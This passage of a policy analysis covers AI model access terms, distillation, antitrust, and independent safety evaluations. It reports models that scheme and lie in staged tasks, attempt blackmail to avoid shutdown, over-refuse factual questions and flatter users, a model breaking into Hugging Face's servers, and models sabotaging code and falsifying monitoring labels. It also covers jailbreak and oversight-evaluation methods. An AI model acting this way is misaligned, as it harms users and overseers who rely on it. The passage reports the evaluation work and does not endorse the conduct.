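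Google Cloud is the only one of the four that explicitly gives customers a right to benchmark. A customer can publish its results if it includes everything others need to repeat the tests and lets Google test the customer's own public products and publish those results. The second condition lets equals test each other's products, which might have suited OpenAI and Anthropic. But a customer needs Google's consent to run or publish tests on behalf of a hyperscale cloud provider (one of the largest sellers of computing power), so Google is more restrictive towards its closest competitors in that business. Google Cloud (2026) lists no change to the benchmarking rule between December 2025 and late July 2026.

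The right to benchmark Gemini does not override Google's ban on using it to develop competing models. ConductAtlas indicates that this ban was still in force in May 2026. A rival that benchmarked Gemini and used the results to plan its next model could therefore face the same argument about its purpose that OpenAI faced.

SpaceXSI restricts the use of outputs most broadly, because its business terms cover training *any* AI system, not only a competing one. Its treatment of test results is less clear. Under the agreement, a customer owns the model's answers, but "performance information relating to the Services" is SpaceXSI's confidential information. A customer might argue that it owns a score it calculated from its own answers, while SpaceXSI could reply that the score is "performance information". xAI's consumer terms of May 2026 also ban "distilling model data", according to ConductAtlas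 (2026).

### Why developers fear a rival's questions

Distillation, which means training a new model on another model's answers, may require only an ordinary API account. The new model can pick up some of the original's abilities for much less than the original research cost.

Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed industrial-scale distillation in 2026 by Chinese developers, who used deceptive methods to get access. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said the Chinese company Moonshot AI had distilled Anthropic's Fable model while developing its Kimi K3.

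Distillation can also make models less safe. A developer can block dangerous requests to its own model, but not to a copy whose weights a competitor has published. The copy may not refuse harmful requests as the original does, and anyone who has the weights can cheaply remove whatever refusals remain.

How much distillation has helped competitors catch up is less clear. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, testified that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months and that distillation had helped narrow the lead to four to six months. Britain's AI Security Institute found a smaller change in a related gap. Open-weight models trailed closed ones in cyber abilities by 6 to 10 months in 2025 and by 4 to 7 months in mid-2026.

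These figures show that followers are catching up but not why. Chinese developers also do their own research and learn from published work, and an improvement in either could also have shortened the lead. The institute's figures compare open models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones. Meserole speaks for companies that want government help against distillation, and the Just Security article is by people who had drafted a legislative proposal on the subject. Distillation probably accounts for some of the change, since several developers reported it independently, but the size of the gap alone doesn't show how much.

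The fear also applies less to OpenAI than to a company trying to catch up. OpenAI already had models of roughly similar ability in 2025, and it kept its strongest ones closed, which made the concern about published copies without safeguards weaker. OpenAI still had something to gain in programming, where Claude Code was ahead.

### Telling evaluation from copying

Volume seems the most natural test, since distillation usually needs a lot of answers. But a careful evaluation can need a lot too. Take again a harmful answer that appears once in ten thousand attempts. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, an evaluator who can only sample answers needs about 30,000 of them:

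n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 0.0001) ≈ 29,956

A test with a thousand such prompts would require about 30 million answers. Few evaluators would run a test that large, but a usage limit low enough to stop copying might also stop a search for rare failures. Someone determined to copy a model can get around the limit by spreading questions over many accounts.

The content of the questions is more informative. An evaluator searching for a rare failure repeats the same prompts many times, while someone collecting training data usually wants variety. Tests of whether Claude refuses requests about self-harm seem less useful for copying its abilities than a large set of worked programming solutions. But a rival could use Claude's refusals to train its own model to refuse better. Programming tests are even more ambiguous, because the same answer can show Claude's ability and give another model an example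 to imitate.

The purpose of access matters most, but the developer can't observe it directly. Someone evaluating Claude and someone copying it may send identical requests. The evaluator needs each answer only long enough to grade it, while the copier keeps it and trains a model on it. That difference arises only after Claude has answered, on computers that Anthropic does not control.

A rival may also have both purposes. OpenAI could have wanted an honest comparison of how the two models respond to someone at risk of suicide, and still have used the result to improve GPT-5. Using it that way would probably be good for the public, but it might count as building a competing product under a broad reading of Anthropic's clause.

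A better approach might be to control the outputs. The companies could agree on a list of tests, run them from a dedicated account, let only the evaluation team see the answers, and delete the answers after grading. Alternatively, a third party could run the tests and give the rival only the scores. Either arrangement would make it much harder for the rival to train on the answers, though it could still learn where its own model was weaker.

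### Independent researchers under the same terms

Terms written with competitors and criminals in mind also apply to academics and non-profit evaluators. OpenAI's agreement forbids customers to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations". A researcher looking for jailbreaks tries to do this to find out whether the safeguards work. The clause applies equally to someone who reports a weakness to OpenAI and someone who uses it to get instructions for a crime.

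Other rules affect less obvious kinds of research:

- A university team that trained a small filter on Grok's outputs, to detect harmful answers, would need permission in SpaceXSI's order form even though nobody would sell the filter as a competitor to Grok.
- Google Cloud lets a customer run benchmarks itself but not "permit a third party" to do so. A hospital that wanted an outside evaluator to test a Google service through the hospital's account might therefore have a problem.
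- Anthropic's current usage policy requires its authorization before anyone uses outputs to train other AI models, according to ConductAtlas. That could cover academic studies of distillation itself.

A developer can enforce these rules without going to court. OpenAI can suspend a customer that breaks its agreement, without notice if speed is reasonably necessary. SpaceXSI normally gives a customer at least two business days to fix a breach before suspending access, but it can close any business account on 30 days' notice without giving a reason. An evaluator who spends months building tests for a model could lose access before finishing them. OpenAI lost its access to Claude in a similar way, but it could afford lawyers and had its own models to work on.

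A safe harbour would reduce this risk. Brundage and colleagues recommend that policymakers and developers create targeted safe harbours for good-faith safety research and auditing, provided auditors follow established best practices. They also want to avoid a "liability gap", presumably a situation in which someone harmed by careless testing has nobody to sue.

It makes sense to address the proposal to both groups because they can offer different protections. A developer can promise not to close a researcher's account or sue over a breach of its own terms, but protecting the researcher from prosecutors and other companies would take legislation. Either version also needs a rule about who decides whether a researcher acted in good faith. If the developer decides, it can still exclude critics by finding fault with their methods. An independent body or a court would be a better judge, although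 a researcher who has just lost access would want an answer within days.

A safe harbour for independent researchers would not have helped OpenAI. One defined by the type of activity might have protected its tests on self-harm and defamation, but not its comparisons of coding or creative writing. Anthropic's exception covered benchmarking as well as safety evaluation, but it was much less secure than a safe harbour.

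### Would an antitrust claim have worked?

If OpenAI had sued Anthropic for monopolisation, as generic drugmakers sued brand drugmakers over samples, it would have had some good arguments about Anthropic's conduct. But it would probably have lost, because it would have struggled to show that Anthropic had a monopoly.

The companies' earlier dealings would have helped OpenAI in an antitrust suit. OpenAI was already Anthropic's customer, whereas Mylan had not been Celgene's, and Anthropic had ended a voluntary arrangement, as the defendant had in *Aspen Skiing*. But the ski companies had run a joint product for years, while Anthropic had sold a service under a contract that already restricted competing use. Anthropic could argue that it was enforcing the arrangement rather than abandoning it.

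Anthropic also sold Claude to almost everyone else, much as Celgene supplied others while refusing Mylan. Anthropic would answer that all its customers face the same ban on competing products. But it supplied Windsurf, a coding tool like Claude Code, until reports suggested that OpenAI would buy it. This and Kaplan's remark about selling to OpenAI suggest that Anthropic cared about who its customers were as well as what they were building. However, the *Colgate* right generally allows a company to choose its customers on that basis.

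It would be harder to show that Anthropic had sacrificed profit. It gave up whatever OpenAI paid, but it saved computing power it could use for other customers. Kaplan had mentioned a shortage of computing power in connection with Windsurf. If Anthropic could sell the same capacity to someone else at the same price, the refusal may have cost it nothing. A brand drugmaker that refuses to sell 5,000 tablets can't make that argument unless the drug is scarce.

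Anthropic would also have offered the breach of contract and the danger of distillation as legitimate reasons. A court might test them as the Maryland judge tested Actelion's safety reason, by looking at internal documents and at how the company treated others. Proof that OpenAI had used Claude Code to build GPT-5 would greatly strengthen the contract reason. The distillation reason would look weaker if Anthropic had no sign that OpenAI was training on Claude's answers, or if it had tolerated similar testing by developers it feared less. The exception for evaluations would help Anthropic on both points, provided it gave OpenAI usable access.

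OpenAI's biggest problem would be that programmers who cannot use Claude can use models from OpenAI, Google or others. By contrast, a judge can plausibly treat a single drug like Daraprim as a market because patients who need it may have no good alternative. OpenAI could try to define a market for Claude alone, but courts are usually reluctant to treat one company's brand as a market. The essential-facilities doctrine would not help much either, since OpenAI released GPT-5 that August without its ordinary access to Claude.

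The substitutes do not help someone who wants to know whether *Claude* is safe. Testing Gemini reveals little about whether Claude will deceive its users, just as testing another drug would not show whether a generic matches Daraprim. But courts applying antitrust law ask whether a refusal harms competition in a market, and losing information about one model's safety does not fit that question well.

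The analysis could change if one developer moved so far ahead that customers had no real alternative, or if several developers refused access together. A joint refusal would fall under section 1 of the Sherman Act, where the *Colgate* right would be a much weaker defence. Meserole testified that antitrust concerns had kept the forum's members from even discussing how to counter distillation. Just Security points out that an agreement to limit the initial release of new models could resemble a restriction on output, which courts may condemn without a detailed inquiry.

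The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, a bill that senators and representatives from both parties introduced in July 2026, would give companies a defence when they work together in good faith against specified AI risks. On distillation, it covers only threats from China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, so it would not protect American developers if several of them agreed to shut out OpenAI for fear of distillation. It also would not give OpenAI a right to use Claude.

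An independent evaluator would have a weaker antitrust claim than OpenAI. Because the evaluator does not sell a competing model, it would have trouble explaining how its exclusion reduced competition, even if Anthropic had refused access only because Anthropic expected a critical report.

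## The 2025 tests by OpenAI and Anthropic of each other's models

In June and July 2025, just before Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude, the two companies tested each other's models by agreement. They published the results on 27 August. The exercise is the clearest evidence so far of what a rival can find when a developer gives it access. The results cover 2025 models, which both companies have since replaced several times.

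### How the exercise worked

Each company ran its own internal safety tests on models the other had already released. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI (2025) says that it used Claude through a public API, and that both companies relaxed some of the safeguards outside the models that would have interfered with the tests. Each company therefore had black-box access with fewer restrictions than a customer would have.

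OpenAI tested whether Claude followed a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, whether it resisted jailbreaks, how often it made up facts, and whether it schemed. In the scheming tests, researchers gave the model a staged task in which misbehaving would give it an advantage, and checked whether it misbehaved and then lied about it.

Anthropic relied more on automation. According to a summary of its report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, agents built on Claude generated thousands of simulated conversations with the OpenAI models. Another agent investigated each model 50 times in open-ended sessions of about 100 turns. Researchers also hand-wrote fictional scenarios in which a model could blackmail someone or leak documents.

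### What each company found

| Test, and who ran it | Claude models | OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a password secret (OpenAI) | Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 both had perfect scores | o3 had a perfect score |
| Answering factual questions without web browsing (OpenAI) | Refused as many as 70% of questions | Refused far less, with more right answers and more invented ones |
| Scheming in 13 staged tasks (OpenAI) | Sonnet 4 had one of the two lowest rates | o3 had the other; o4-mini did poorly |
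| Helping simulated users do harm (Anthropic) | Opus 4 usually resisted; Sonnet 4 was about as cautious as o3 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing |
| Encouraging a simulated user's delusions (Anthropic) | Most frequent in Opus 4 | Most frequent in GPT-4.1 |
| Refusing without good reason in extreme cases (Anthropic) | Sonnet 4: under 1% | o3: about 4% |

The 70% figure is easy to misread. On a test of short factual questions, OpenAI found that o3 and the two Claude models had roughly the same ratio of right to wrong answers, but the Claude models attempted far fewer questions. If two models each get half of their attempts right, then on 100 questions a model that refuses 70 gives 15 right answers and 15 wrong ones, while a model that attempts them all gives 50 of each. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. OpenAI had also switched off web browsing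 to make the test hard, and noted that the test was almost trivial for models with browsing.

Anthropic's findings on misuse were more worrying. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini gave detailed help with making drugs, developing biological weapons and planning terrorist attacks, often after little more than a direct request. But the users were simulated and some safeguards were off, so a member of the public might not have got the same answers from ChatGPT. According to a passage of its report quoted by VentureBeat, Anthropic was also measuring what the models would try to do, not whether they would succeed.

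All the models showed some sycophancy, which means flattering users or agreeing with them too readily. In the worst cases, a model at first objected to a simulated user's paranoid beliefs but later endorsed them. Every model Anthropic tested, including its own, would also attempt blackmail to avoid being shut down if a scenario gave it a strong enough reason and an easy opportunity.

OpenAI ran each scheming task 100 times per model, which is enough to find common misbehaviour but not rare misbehaviour. If a model never schemed in 100 runs, its true rate on that task could still be almost 3%, at the usual 95% level of confidence:

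1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.0295

Neither company's models were clearly better overall. Anthropic judged o3 better aligned than its own Opus 4 on most measures, and OpenAI reported that Claude was the best at following a developer's instructions when a user's requests conflicted with them. The findings are more credible because both companies published results that favoured a competitor.

### What a rival added

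OpenAI reported learning a fairly modest amount from Anthropic's tests. Its own tests had already suggested that its reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, were more robust than its other models. The weaknesses Anthropic found mostly matched problems OpenAI was already working on. The newer findings concerned subjects OpenAI had not concentrated on, such as whistleblowing and what Anthropic called "bizarre behavior".

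The public probably learned more than OpenAI did. A company may know that its model helps too readily with dangerous requests and still describe the problem mildly, but here a competitor described it. VentureBeat also quotes Anthropic's argument that no single research team can explore all the useful ideas for tests. That seems right, since someone has to think of a scenario before anyone can test it.

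OpenAI also found a flaw in one of its own jailbreak tests, which disguised each of 60 forbidden questions in about 20 ways and used an automatic grader to score the answers. Claude scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini, but when OpenAI's staff read through the errors, they concluded that most of the gap came from the grader. In one example, a prompt asked how a landlord could conceal discrimination against families and disabled people. Opus 4 replied with advice on screening tenants lawfully, and the grader counted this as a failure. The grader made such mistakes with every model, but more often with Claude, which tended to redirect a request where other models flatly refused.

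OpenAI checked the errors and published the correction, although the raw scores made its own models look better. A rival that had compelled access by law might not do the same. A law that gave rivals access would therefore need to let the developer see the transcripts and respond to them before publication.

### What limited the exercise

OpenAI warned against treating the results as a direct comparison of the models. Its staff had written most of the scheming tasks to catch scheming by OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. The prompts in which a user's request conflicts with the developer's instructions came from people who had been attacking OpenAI's models, and OpenAI reused them on Claude. Claude may have other weaknesses that these prompts would not expose.

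Anthropic had similar trouble with unfamiliar systems. Its testing software did not use the API in the way OpenAI recommends, which may have put the reasoning models at a disadvantage. It left out o3-pro because the software did not support that model well. Some of its tests involve writing the opening words of a model's answer, which OpenAI's API did not let outsiders do. Anthropic also used Claude to summarise and score much of the output, so any bias Claude had about good behaviour could have affected the scores.

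The restriction to released models mattered more than any of this, because the public was already using every model in the exercise and no finding could have delayed a launch. OpenAI had already released GPT-5 by the time the reports came out. Neither company examined the other's weights or activations.

The tests also depended on both companies' consent. Each had something to offer the other, which a university or a small non-profit does not. The Claude cut-off showed how quickly relations could change, although Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, said it was unrelated to the tests, according to TechBriefly (2025). Nicholas Carlini, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said he wanted OpenAI's safety researchers to keep their access to Claude and hoped such tests would become more regular.

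This work may not have required a rival. An independent evaluator with the same API access, the same relaxed safeguards and copies of the tests could have run nearly all of it. The rivals' advantage was their tests, which a company can share without giving a competitor access to its models. Anthropic published its evaluation materials so that others could use them.

### Whether the companies have repeated it

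OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have published a second round of tests of each other's models by early December 2026. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* indicates that they came close to one before a series of cybersecurity incidents involving OpenAI's technology.

One-sided testing has continued, and Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists several later studies of other companies' models. In October 2025, Anthropic researchers asked models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI more than 300,000 questions involving conflicts of values. The same month they released Petri, a free tool that automates much of the kind of auditing they had done in the summer, and in January 2026 they published an updated version with results for newer models. A study from July 2026 describes models from several developers sabotaging code, assisting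 fraud and falsifying the labels used to monitor AI systems. The public can learn much of what it would from a mutual exercise by reading such studies, but the developer under test has not agreed to lower its safeguards or to answer the findings.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies had already discussed forming a standards body. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* later reported that they hoped to launch it, without government oversight, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Shared standards could make mutual testing easier, but a standards body would not by itself give anyone access to a model.

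### Antitrust law as an obstacle

Companies often cite antitrust law as the reason they do not cooperate more. Under section 1 of the Sherman Act, courts condemn the most obvious restraints of trade, such as price-fixing, without a detailed inquiry. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

An agreement to test each other's released models does not restrict prices or output, so it would probably survive an antitrust challenge. Testing unreleased models is riskier because a company learns what a competitor's next model can do and roughly when it will come out, and could use that knowledge to delay its own launch or keep its prices high. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that fear of antitrust scrutiny may be why the 2025 tests covered only released models. An agreement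 to pause development would be riskier still, because it limits output directly.

In 2000 the Justice Department and the FTC issued guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which included "safety zones" for arrangements unlikely to do harm. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, saying that they relied on outdated policy and did not reflect changes in the law. Andrew Ferguson, an FTC commissioner who later became its chair, dissented. The agencies have since asked for comments on a replacement.

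The remaining options fit AI testing poorly. A federal law on joint research guarantees that courts will judge qualifying projects under the rule of reason, and it can limit damages to the plaintiff's actual loss instead of the usual three times that amount. But it excludes agreements that restrict output, and companies need a formal arrangement to register under it. A company can also ask the Justice Department to review a plan in advance, but Just Security points out that this often takes months. A researcher who finds a dangerous flaw that a competitor's model may share needs an answer within days.

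Employees of leading developers often say in private meetings that their lawyers' antitrust worries are a central reason for the lack of cooperation, according to Just Security. But OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models without an antitrust exemption about six months after the agencies withdrew the guidelines. And in September 2026 OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company saw no need for an antitrust waiver to work with Anthropic and Google on safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

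A company that would rather not show its models to a competitor can also use antitrust law as a convenient excuse. The legal risk probably does discourage joint pauses and tests of unreleased models. It is a much weaker explanation for why there has been no second round of tests on released models. Commercial rivalry and the staff time required seem more likely causes.

### The bill to protect cooperation

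Legislators introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act on 23 July 2026 and modelled it on a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyberattacks without fear of antitrust suits. By mid-September the proposal had become part of the annual defence bill, according to a person familiar with the matter cited by Claims Journal.

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) covers six kinds of risk:

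- theft, distillation or weaponisation of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, in a way that seriously threatens national security;
- substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons;
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee, control or shut down an AI system;
- AI that improves itself or other AI in a way that could cause any of the above; and
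- security weaknesses that could lead to any of these harms or give one of the four countries access.

The bill would protect two kinds of conduct. Companies could exchange information or assistance about a covered risk without notifying anyone. They could also agree to delay or limit the release, development, training, testing or evaluation of AI, but only if they first sent the Justice Department a written notice describing the risk and the proposed restriction.

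In either case, a company sued under antitrust law would have to prove that it acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk. The bill defines "exclusive purpose" to mean that no more than an insubstantial part of the action served any other purpose. A company that received information would also need internal controls to limit the use of that information for other purposes.

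These conditions would cover only part of a repeat of the 2025 exercise. They would cover tests of whether a model helps with biological weapons, and probably tests of whether it deceives the people overseeing it. Tests for invented facts or flattery would remain under ordinary antitrust law. Even the protected tests could create legal risk if a company used the results to make its product more attractive as well as safer, because that might count as a second purpose.

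The bill also would not compel access, so a developer could still refuse to let a rival or an independent evaluator test its model. But it might increase access indirectly. Just Security gives the example of developers that would like to offer the government more than the 30 days of voluntary pre-release testing envisaged in a recent executive order, but fear falling behind rivals if they do so alone. Under the bill, they could agree to do it together.

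### Whether the bill could shelter collusion

If the three leading developers agreed to hold back their next models for six months because of the danger of cyberattacks, the delay might be wise. It would also spare them the cost of racing each other and let them keep selling their current models without new competition. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that critics suspect the companies' safety proposals are partly meant to protect them from smaller rivals.

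The bill's supporters answer that its safeguards would prevent such abuse. It is "highly unlikely", according to an article in Just Security whose authors' institute advised the sponsors on the text. The burden of proof is a real obstacle to abuse, since an internal message about protecting profits could defeat the defence. Private plaintiffs could still sue over anything outside the exemption, and the Justice Department could ask a court to stop a protected agreement that was likely to increase the covered risks overall.

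The bill's safeguards are narrower than its sponsors' summary suggests. According to Office of Sen. Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), companies must notify the Justice Department before any coordinated action, and price-fixing, market allocation, boycotts and monopolisation remain illegal. The bill itself requires notice only for agreements to delay or limit AI, and its explicit ban on those illegal practices applies only to the clause on sharing information. A court might well decide that a price-fixing agreement could never have safety as its exclusive purpose, but a boycott is less clear, because refusing to supply someone can be a way of limiting the use of AI.

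The notices would also stay secret. A customer or small developer harmed by an agreement might not know that it existed, and would have to sue to find out whether the stated reason was sincere, much as the plaintiffs did in the Tracleer litigation. If the companies proved their good faith, the Justice Department could stop them only by showing that they were making AI more dangerous, and evidence of higher prices or less choice would not be enough.

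The clause on limiting "testing, or evaluation" matters most for access. Developers might use it to agree not to give outsiders white-box access, arguing that a leak could help a foreign government steal a model. Without the bill, such an agreement would risk an antitrust suit, although an evaluator that sells no competing model would have trouble bringing one. The bill would give the companies a defence if they could show that security was their only real motive.

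Deleting those words would have a drawback for Congress to weigh, because tests can be dangerous. During an evaluation in 2026, an OpenAI model broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Developers might reasonably agree not to run certain tests until they can contain them. Publishing the notices, with sensitive details removed, would at least show evaluators that developers had agreed to keep them out and the reason they gave.

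## Outside evaluators admitted by agreement in 2026

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to let independent evaluators work inside the company, although no law required it. Amodei made the first promise in September, in an essay that Gyges quotes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026). He committed Anthropic to giving a team of outsiders "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how they were trained. He compared this to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise on 12 September. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which developers pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

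The promises came after an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's servers. Apollo Research argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught that problem, because it arose much earlier in development. An evaluator who sees only the final version also learns little about whether the company monitors all its internal uses of a model, or how its staff respond to warnings.

### The negotiations

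Amodei had said evaluators should publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". Anthropic and OpenAI privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two unnamed people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026).

The companies feared that evaluators would take their secrets to rivals. An evaluator's staff may later join a company that builds competing models. The companies and evaluators discussed having the developer's employees observe the evaluators at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

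Both measures have drawbacks. An engineer who thinks a safety test was rushed is less likely to say so while a colleague is watching. Barring evaluators from working at several developers would make it harder to compare two companies' practices, and few people are qualified to do this work. The bar would do less damage if it applied only to individuals and left their organisations free to work at several developers. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so the companies evidently did not bar whole organisations.

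Developers also have some reason to worry about security, because an evaluator that holds several developers' secrets is an attractive target. METR's *Updates* describes two incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key that gave API access to public models and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

The hardest problem is that a trade secret can also be evidence of risk. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions. For example, a new training method might make a model much better at programming but also better at hiding its intentions. An evaluator could hardly explain the danger without describing the method, and a competitor would benefit from learning that it works.

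### METR at Anthropic

Two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR access similar to that of its own employees. Six METR employees received company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require narrow redactions.

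Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. They have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic says it can't make all its safety information public, because some would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It therefore shows the information to evaluators, who publish evidence and conclusions. How well this works depends on how much evidence remains after the redactions.

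METR published its first results under the arrangement on 5 November. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR found that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025. It also estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research.

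METR could state its overall conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said competitors could use the confidential material to speed up their own work. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. It used that right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

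METR disagreed with Anthropic despite the redactions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which Anthropic published the same day, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

Readers cannot check METR's estimate of the acceleration. Anthropic, which has seen all the evidence, broadly agrees with the conclusions. But its agreement is only modest support, because the result fits Amodei's argument that developers should slow down and might also impress investors.

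On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused in a letter on 4 December. She accepted that the redactions made it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. Byrne (2026) replied the same day that commercial sensitivity might justify withholding the material from the public, but that it did not prevent Anthropic from giving it to a committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

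Byrne's distinction seems right. White's stated concern was that the information could help competitors, and a confidential copy would help them only if it leaked. Anthropic might reasonably think politicians and their staff would protect technical secrets less well than METR does. Even so, an elected committee had to ask a private company for the evidence behind findings the company called serious.

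### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four outside groups. Each has an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and request that publication be delayed.

Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. They are studying whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results, and can set its own priorities in doing so. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will review the quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests. Goodfire, a company that analyses the internals of AI models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training.

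The published terms differ from METR's at Anthropic in several ways.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or duration | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Close to an employee's | Selected models, training checkpoints, data, monitoring systems and staff | A handful of models, selected tests, many past transcripts and safety documents |
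| Limits on publication | Redactions, but no veto | Redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Redactions, and no results on internal-only models |
| What it can disclose about those limits | Whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether findings depended on it | How redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them | What access it requested and what OpenAI declined |

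Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more access as the work goes on, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. If they disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee will also receive the unredacted report.

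The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most troubling term. Developers promised embedded evaluations partly because the most serious risks may arise before release, and Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. If Transluce found that this model deceived its supervisors, the board committee would learn of it but the public would not. OpenAI could argue that publishing details of an unreleased model would reveal its launch plans to competitors. Delaying publication until the model's release would address part of that concern, but some internal models may never be released.

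Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI has an unusual rule on conversations with employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo as saying that it can't publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitor was switched off for two weeks, Apollo could publish this if it found the gap in the monitor's logs. Otherwise it would have to ask OpenAI for a formal statement, and if OpenAI declined, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had refused and how the refusal limited Apollo's conclusions.

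There is a case for the rule, because employees can be mistaken and it is easier to hold the company to a formal statement than to a casual remark. But the rule also gives OpenAI some control over evidence that exists only in people's memories, such as whether a manager dismissed a warning.

If an OpenAI employee who is not on an approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo also has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This would probably discourage employees from raising concerns privately. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that interviews reveal what evaluators are missing. She also criticised OpenAI for giving none of the assessors access to Slack, where staff discuss their work. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to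 speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Tomek Korbak, a former OpenAI employee who had been the technical contact for two outside investigations of the Hugging Face attack, was harsher, calling Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to retreat from quietly. OpenAI had recently fired Korbak and two other safety employees, so he is not a neutral witness, but the published terms support his point about access. Mowshowitz agrees that the pilots fall short of Altman's promise but welcomes them because they are voluntary.

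### Apollo's complaint

By early December, Apollo Research and OpenAI were publicly disputing what they had agreed to. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation.

The scope matters because of what Apollo set out to test. OpenAI's announcement listed four claims:

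- training did not encourage subversion;
- strong tests do not bring it out;
- models have not attempted it during internal use; and
- monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Records from one part of one training run could be relevant to the first claim, but they can't show how models behaved when OpenAI's staff later used them. Nightingale's researchers warned that the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a firm conclusion, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

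It's unclear who is right, since the full contract is not public. The work was planned in stages, so OpenAI may have meant to begin narrowly and add the rest later. Apollo had insisted on the right to explain the conditions and limitations of its work. That right let outsiders hear about the dispute within weeks, before a report existed, but it did not give Apollo any more access.

### Who chooses the evaluators, and who pays them

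Anthropic and OpenAI both chose their own evaluators, and OpenAI must also approve each Transluce employee who takes part. It can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those are sensible grounds, but a company could also use them to exclude critics.

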